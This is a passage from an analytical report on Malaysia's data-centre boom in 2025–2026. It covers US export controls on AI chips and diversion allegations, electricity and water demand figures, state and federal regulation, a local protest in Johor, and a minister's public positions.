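US policy first loosened a little. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licences to export certain chips to China.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, was under scrutiny over the alleged diversion of AI chips to China, Teoh reported. It has a Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, and was building a large data centre in Kota Tinggi, Johor. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows the data centre under construction in October.

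Malaysia's position on Speedmatrix shifted within days. On 10 November, Johari, who had succeeded Zafrul at MITI, said the company was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign request. Three days later, MITI said it had not cleared anyone and was checking with customs whether chips brought into Malaysia had left again, and if so, whether legally. Anwar said the same day that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out through Malaysia. On 19 November, a deputy minister said the authorities would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). Singapore had brought the criminal charges over the 2025 servers, while Malaysia was still trying to establish whether there was an offence to prosecute.

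The US rule took effect on the same day. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) linked the rule to pressure on the Commerce Department after reports that the department had ignored smuggling. The rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has a separate control for each route.

The US measure requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Chips for companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Google, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle can therefore keep equipping their Malaysian sites, while a Malaysian operator such as YTL Power needs a licence. The same would apply to Malaysia's planned Sovereign AI Cloud if a Malaysian body buys advanced chips for it. This is awkward for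 the Malaysian government, which wants domestic capability as well as foreign investment.

To control the use of chips where they are installed, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP. The diffusion rule's national cap assumed about 15,800 TPP per GPU, so the threshold equals about 760 of those GPUs, or less than 2 MW at AmInvestment's ratio. It would take fewer newer chips to reach it. If roughly half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW does serve Chinese customers, much of that capacity could be affected.

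Operators cannot easily avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites, because linked data centres count together. A centre that takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips also needs a licence, and the exemption for American companies does not cover this control. Centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule is not a ban, as BIS will decide case by case. It also exempts commercial recommender systems of the kind social media companies use. This exemption might cover some of ByteDance's work for TikTok, but not training a large language model.

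Johari said on 18 November that operators should comply, as AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported. He also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on serving third parties. MITI would inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once it had official details, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). (Liew had counted 143 approved projects a year earlier, and it is not clear why the number is now lower.)

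On 1 December, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of the companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, because Malaysian authorities lacked proper records of the customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). The admission was also damaging for the 2025 permit rule, because smugglers don't apply for permits and officials will struggle to notice missing chips if they don't know which ones were imported.

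Malaysia still attracted RM123.5 billion in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026), but Mustaffa also saw a risk to projects that rely on Chinese demand. Before the rule came out, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had already stalled and that the delays could last six months. YTL Power lost RM5.5 billion, an eighth of its market value, in a week as investors tried to work out how much business it did with Megaspeed. More controls may follow, since US lawmakers want to include several in the annual defence bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

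Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, was still unratified in June 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026). The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reported that Johari promised in July to consult MPs before the government decided on ratification. The chip rules apply either way, because they are US law and bind whoever exports, transfers or operates the chips. Tariffs still give Washington leverage over how strictly Malaysia enforces them. The November rule lists import restrictions among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. Two weeks after it was issued, Johari warned that US tariffs on Malaysian goods could reach 28 percent and asked Washington to take Malaysia's commitments under the agreement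 into account, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026).

### Gobind's own position

Gobind appears to have said very little in public about chip controls, and other people's statements about them are not evidence of his views. When parliament discussed the diffusion rule in February 2025, Liew answered on chips, while Gobind had given the house his investment total the day before. Zafrul gave the account of the task force and promised tighter regulation. Johari gave the main answers on the November 2026 rule.

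This is largely because MITI runs both trade talks and strategic permits. But the controls matter to his argument for keeping AI infrastructure within Malaysia's jurisdiction. A data centre in Johor is under Malaysian law, but its owner may now need a US licence to buy the chips and another to rent them to a Chinese customer. Malaysia can still gain from having the servers nearby, but it has less control over them than he suggests.

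## Electricity, water and local protest, 2024 to December 2026

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs additional electricity to cool them. Many centres evaporate water to carry the heat away, which saves electricity but takes water out of the local supply. Others cool with air or recirculate water in a closed loop.

The industry commonly measures efficiency in two ways. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a centre's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches its computing equipment. A centre that draws 130 MW to run 100 MW of servers has a PUE of 1.3, and the ideal is 1. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water a centre uses for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment consumes. Because both are ratios, a very large centre can do well on them and still strain local electricity and water supplies.

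### Power: too little or too much?

By December 2024, companies had applied for more than 11,000 MW of power for data centres, according to AMRO, or about 41 percent of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity of 27,000 MW. But companies don't build everything they apply for, and the centres they do build use much less than their maximum. In June 2025, data centres drew 47 percent of the demand they had declared. By April 2026 they were drawing 1,102 MW, or 54 percent of an approved 2,050 MW, as Choy (2026) reported in *Malaysia's data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity*. The amount they drew had still grown by more than 80 percent since June 2025.

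Whether the share is "half" also depends on which total is used. Bernama's *TNB Supplies Power To 36 Data Centres Through 1Q 2026* (2026) gives a much higher total for the supply planned for operating centres, and The Star's *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told* (2026) gives an even higher one for all approved projects.

| GW | What it measures | Date | Source |
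|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | Power that data centres drew | April 2026 | Choy |
| 2.05 | Their maximum approved demand | April 2026 | Choy |
| 4.5 | Planned supply for 36 operating centres | First quarter of 2026 | Bernama |
| 3.8 | Maximum demand of 23 centres under construction | July 2026 | Bernama |
| 8.39 | Projected maximum demand in 2030 | October 2026 | The Star |
| 12.3 | Supply approved for all projects | August 2026 | The Star |

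The 4.5 GW probably covers the operating centres at their full planned size, while the 2.05 GW covers only what they may draw now. They were using about a quarter of the 4.5 GW.

The official forecast of data centres' power demand in 2030 has risen slightly since December 2024, when the energy and water ministry expected 7.7 GW, according to Media Selangor's *Data centres to need 20.9GW of power by 2040* (2024). The forecast for 2035 has fallen. The energy and water minister, Fadillah Yusof, once told Reuters that data centres would use 52 percent of the peninsula's electricity by then, Varadhan and Tang reported. In July 2026 his ministry put the share at 31 percent, compared with 7 percent now. AMRO projects 3 to 4 GW of capacity by 2029, less than half the ministry's current forecast of demand a year later. Whether Malaysia needs many new power plants depends heavily on which projection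 is more accurate.

Power plants built for data centres that never use their electricity become stranded assets, and other customers may have to pay for them. Liew, the deputy trade minister, raised this risk in November 2025. According to Choy, he told parliament that some applications were probably speculative, judging by applicants' commitments from customers and by actual power use. The government had revised its projections to account for this, and wanted data centres to reach 85 percent of their declared demand. On the April 2026 figures, they would have had to use another 640 MW to reach that level. The new US chip rule adds to the risk, because a centre that loses its Chinese customers may not fill its capacity.

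The short-term worry is a power shortage. Data centres used a record 9.3 percent of electricity in one hot week of August 2026, while hydroelectric dams were very low, according to Business Today's *Data Centres Drive Malaysia's Power Demand To Record High* (2026). The government wants 9 GW of new gas-fired capacity by 2032, but none of it will arrive in 2026 or 2027. In the meantime, the Energy Commission plans to get more out of existing plants. Zulkifli (2026), in *Bekalan tenaga negara stabil di sebalik lonjakan pusat data*, reported an assurance on 30 November that supply would be sufficient for the next two years. That is plausible, since AMRO cites a projected reserve margin (capacity beyond peak demand) of 28 to 36 percent through 2030. But the assurance doesn't cover the early 2030s, when the larger projects should be running.

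### Water: small nationally, large in Johor

AMRO estimates that every 100 MW of data-centre capacity needs about 4.2 million litres of water a day, the amount 10,000 people use. At that rate, the 3 to 4 GW it projects for 2029 would need 126 to 168 million litres a day, the amount 300,000 to 400,000 people use.

This is an upper estimate for that much capacity. It assumes that the centres run at full power and that all of them use water-intensive cooling. In practice, operating centres reported using 28.68 million litres a day in January 2026, about 51 percent of their approved demand, according to Choy. Set against the 2,050 MW of approved power, that is 1.4 million litres per 100 MW, a third of AMRO's rate. If the same ratio held, 3 to 4 GW would need 42 to 56 million litres a day. (The power figure is from three months later than the water figure, so the ratio is rough.)

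Data centres' low water use is partly a result of rationing. In 2024, 13 data centres in Johor asked for 29.1 million litres a day and received an allocation of 6.1 million, or 21 percent. Nine in Selangor got 28 percent of the 5.71 million they asked for, as Choy (2025) reported in *Water supply to data centres only 21% to 28% of initial requests*. Some of the companies may have asked for more than they needed. Either way, the low use isn't evidence that Malaysia has plenty of water to spare, because the allocations limit how much the centres can use.

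The government's projection of data centres' water demand is far above what AMRO's rate gives for 3 to 4 GW. Working from planning permissions, Fadillah expected data centres to need 384 million litres a day in Johor by 2030, 73.88 million in Selangor and 56 million in Negeri Sembilan. The total, about 514 million, would be enough for more than 12 GW of data centres at AMRO's rate, so the projection seems to assume that companies will build nearly everything they have permission for, which they probably won't. But Johor's share would equal 19 percent of all the water the state used in 2024, compared with just over 1 percent for Selangor, so the national average hides most of the strain on Johor.

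### How the rules tightened

Malaysia first competed for data centres on speed. The Green Lane Pathway, introduced in August 2023, sped up approvals and grid connections. TransitionZero, an energy research group, thinks the lack of mandatory efficiency and sustainability standards also attracted investors.

According to AMRO, Johor rejected about 30 percent of the applications it received between June and October 2024, mostly because operators had not shown that they would use resources sustainably. National planning guidelines followed in November 2024. They restrict new centres to commercial and industrial areas and require buffer zones near homes to limit noise. A second set, issued in December, covers energy efficiency (PUE), water efficiency (WUE) and carbon emissions, and ties some of its standards to tax relief. A company that misses those standards loses the tax relief but can still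 build if it has its other approvals. This may be why AMRO praises Malaysia's rules as more systematic than its neighbours' while TransitionZero sees a lack of mandates.

In 2025 the government turned to pricing. The electricity tariff revision that threatened to raise data centres' bills came in July, the same month as the national Data Centre Framework. Malay Mail (2025) reported that Fadillah's ministry had also been studying a special water tariff and a penalty for operators that use less water than they reserved. The penalty would address the same problem that stranded power plants pose, since a water company has to pay for pipes even if the data centre doesn't use them.

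The special tariff is RM5.30 per cubic metre (1,000 litres), and data centres also pay a capital contribution towards the pipes that serve them. Even at AMRO's high rate of use, a 100 MW centre would pay only about RM8 million a year for water. That is unlikely to deter a project that costs billions, so the tariff is better understood as a way to recover costs. Fadillah said the two charges would cover construction and maintenance, but he also said no revenue estimates were available yet, so his assurance is hard to check. In December 2025 his deputy told the senate that developers would bear the full cost of upgrading the power and water networks for data centres, according to Bernama's *Data centre demand will not cause domestic water tariff hike* (2025).

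Johor went further late that year and banned two categories of extremely water-intensive data centres, which can need up to 50 million litres a day, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia's data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026). One centre of that size would use more water than all of Malaysia's operating centres reported using in January 2026. The ban therefore does not affect most designs. New projects in Johor must also show where their electricity will come from, and the state increasingly expects some of it to be renewable.

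It is less clear whether Johor also paused new projects. Bernama reported that a member of parliament asked MITI in February 2026 about the state's move to defer new data centres until 2027 for lack of water. MITI replied that, as of January, water shortages had not delayed or endangered any investment, according to EdgeProp's *No postponement of data centre investments due to water supply constraints* (2026). Both accounts could be right if the deferral applied only to projects not yet approved.

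Anwar's federal restriction on non-AI centres was in place by then. In July 2026, MITI promised to approve projects only where there was enough power and water for residents and local industry, according to The Star's *Government to approve data centre projects only if energy, water supply are sufficient* (2026). Fadillah said approvals would also have to fit local grid plans and encouraged data centres to generate some of their own electricity, as Ikram and Achariam (2026) reported in *Data centres to guzzle one-third of Malaysia's electricity by 2035*.

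### Gelang Patah and Selangor

On 7 February 2026, more than 50 people protested in Gelang Patah, southern Johor, outside the construction site of a data centre for the Chinese company Zdata Technologies, less than a kilometre from homes. It was the first protest of its kind in Malaysia. The protesters represented nearly 1,000 residents of four housing estates and complained about dust and possible disruption to their water supply. The developers did not meet them, and they left after about 90 minutes, according to The Sun Daily's *Arthur* (2026). The environment minister, Arthur Joseph Kurup, said his ministry would look into the residents' concerns.

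Zdata later told Reuters that its centre uses only treated wastewater. If so, it will take little drinking water, which addresses one of the residents' main fears. Using wastewater doesn't reduce the dust, however, and national statistics on water and power don't measure that kind of harm. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) in Singapore notes that residents near Johor construction sites also increasingly worry about structural damage and their long-term health.

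The protest may matter more to investors than its size suggests. Muhammad Najib Razali, a property economist at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, told The Sun Daily that developers could no longer assume they would get treated water and grid power on demand (*Johor residents raise concerns over data centre construction*, 2026). He said land with its own source of recycled water was becoming more valuable, while sites that relied on the public supply faced more uncertainty.

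In Selangor, the dispute has been more political. In April 2026 the opposition Socialist Party criticised a RM1.75 billion hyperscale project for putting corporations before communities, Gulf Times reported. The state has not banned any type of data centre. Ng Sze Han, who oversees investment for the state government, said Selangor was checking proposals against international efficiency standards and requiring 30 percent local content, because past projects had done little for the local economy. In August he said data centres had so far put no pressure on household water, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre demand in S'gor doesn't place pressure on domestic water supply* (2026). In September the state government guaranteed that data centres would not affect residents' water or electricity, Mohd Noor (2026) reported in *Pusat data di Selangor tidak ganggu bekalan air, elektrik rakyat*.

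The water part of that guarantee is reasonable on current projections. Selangor's new Rasau treatment plant should produce 1,400 million litres a day by 2029, about 19 times what Fadillah expected the state's data centres to need in 2030. However, his projection predates Google's November 2026 plans for two more Selangor campuses. Electricity is harder for a state to guarantee because the supply depends on the national grid.

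### Who should have checked the water?

On 13 October 2026, Fadillah's deputy, Abdul Rahman Mohamad, told parliament that the government might require data centres to manage their own water supplies. Those near reservoirs, for example, might have to draw water solely for their own operations (Sheik Mazrul, 2026, *Govt mulls requiring data centres to manage own water supply*).

Charles Santiago, a former chairman of the water regulator SPAN, responded the next day. He asked where the data centres would get this water, since the state operators supply treated drinking water, and whether anyone had properly considered centres already running or under construction. Palansamy (2026) reported in *Ex-Span chief questions data centre water source plan, warns of public costs* that the deputy minister's comments suggested to Santiago that the government had not planned the industry carefully before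 letting it grow. His point about timing is stronger than his question about supply, because a new centre can choose a site near a wastewater plant, while an existing one may need expensive new pipes. The supply question is easier to answer, as Zdata's use of treated wastewater shows, though a centre that draws on a nearby reservoir still shares that source with other users.

A day later, Johari, the MITI minister, blamed the states, telling parliament that they sometimes get excited about data centres and "don't calculate how much water is actually available" (Alhadjri, 2026, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres*). He said water is a state matter and that he had repeatedly told state governments to be careful.

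This criticism is only partly fair. In June, Fadillah had said that state water operators assess whether there is enough water, SPAN coordinates their work, and the results go to the Data Centre Task Force, which Johari chairs with Gobind. If this process works, the task force should catch a state that promises too much, but it will be too late if the state makes its promises before the task force sees the project. Johor is also an odd target, since it had been rejecting applications and cutting water allocations since 2024.

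A firmer condition followed on 23 November. Saidina (2026) reported in *Pembangunan pusat data harus berupaya pastikan bekalan air cukup* that companies would not be allowed to build new data centres unless they could secure enough water without affecting households. Johor's record is its best answer to Johari, and the state already applies a version of this condition by banning the designs that use the most water. The condition does not cover centres already built or approved, so Santiago's question about them remains unanswered.

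### What Gobind said, and what he can enforce

In July 2024 Gobind defended data centres despite their heavy use of resources. At Davos in January 2025 he treated the problem as one of energy supply, telling CGTN Europe that Malaysia had changed its energy policies to meet the demand and could sustain the growth for the next five to ten years. He also pointed to Anwar's push for a shared Southeast Asian power grid. He did not mention water or people living near data centres, and the fast approvals he praised in the same interview leave less time to consider either.

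By May 2026, three months after Gelang Patah, Gobind was acknowledging public concerns about energy, water and noise. "Let's be realistic", he said at the launch of the Australian company NEXTDC's centre in Petaling Jaya, because people do ask whether there is enough energy and water, and they worry about noise. The Star reported that he wanted the industry to "manage these conversations" and explain to residents what was happening. Explanations help if residents have misunderstood a project, but they do little about real dust or noise.

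At the same event he announced that all the states would be invited to join the Data Centre Task Force, at the request of a state chief minister, according to The Star. Selangor's chief minister, Amirudin Shari, had just called for federal and state authorities to work out together how many data centres the country needs. Membership would let the states warn of water shortages before a federal agency encourages an investor. It would also make it harder for either side to blame the other, as Johari did five months later.

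On 12 November 2026, Gobind said that public concerns about energy and water were legitimate and must be addressed, according to The Star's *Data centre energy, water concerns must be addressed, says Gobind* (2026). This went further than the May statement by accepting that the concerns call for more than a better explanation. The change was one of emphasis, since he had acknowledged data centres' use of resources from the start and still called them essential in December 2026. The measures that restrict data centres came from Johor, the energy and water ministry, MITI and Anwar.

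Gobind has few ways to enforce his view. He could press MDEC to make Malaysia Digital benefits depend on water and power use, write tougher standards into the national framework, or use his position as co-chair to delay a weak application. None of these would help much once a centre is running. Simon Cooper, a NEXTDC executive, said at the May launch that residents who find the site too noisy can write to the local council, which would have the company measure the noise and fix it if necessary. Residents with complaints about water would have to go to the state.
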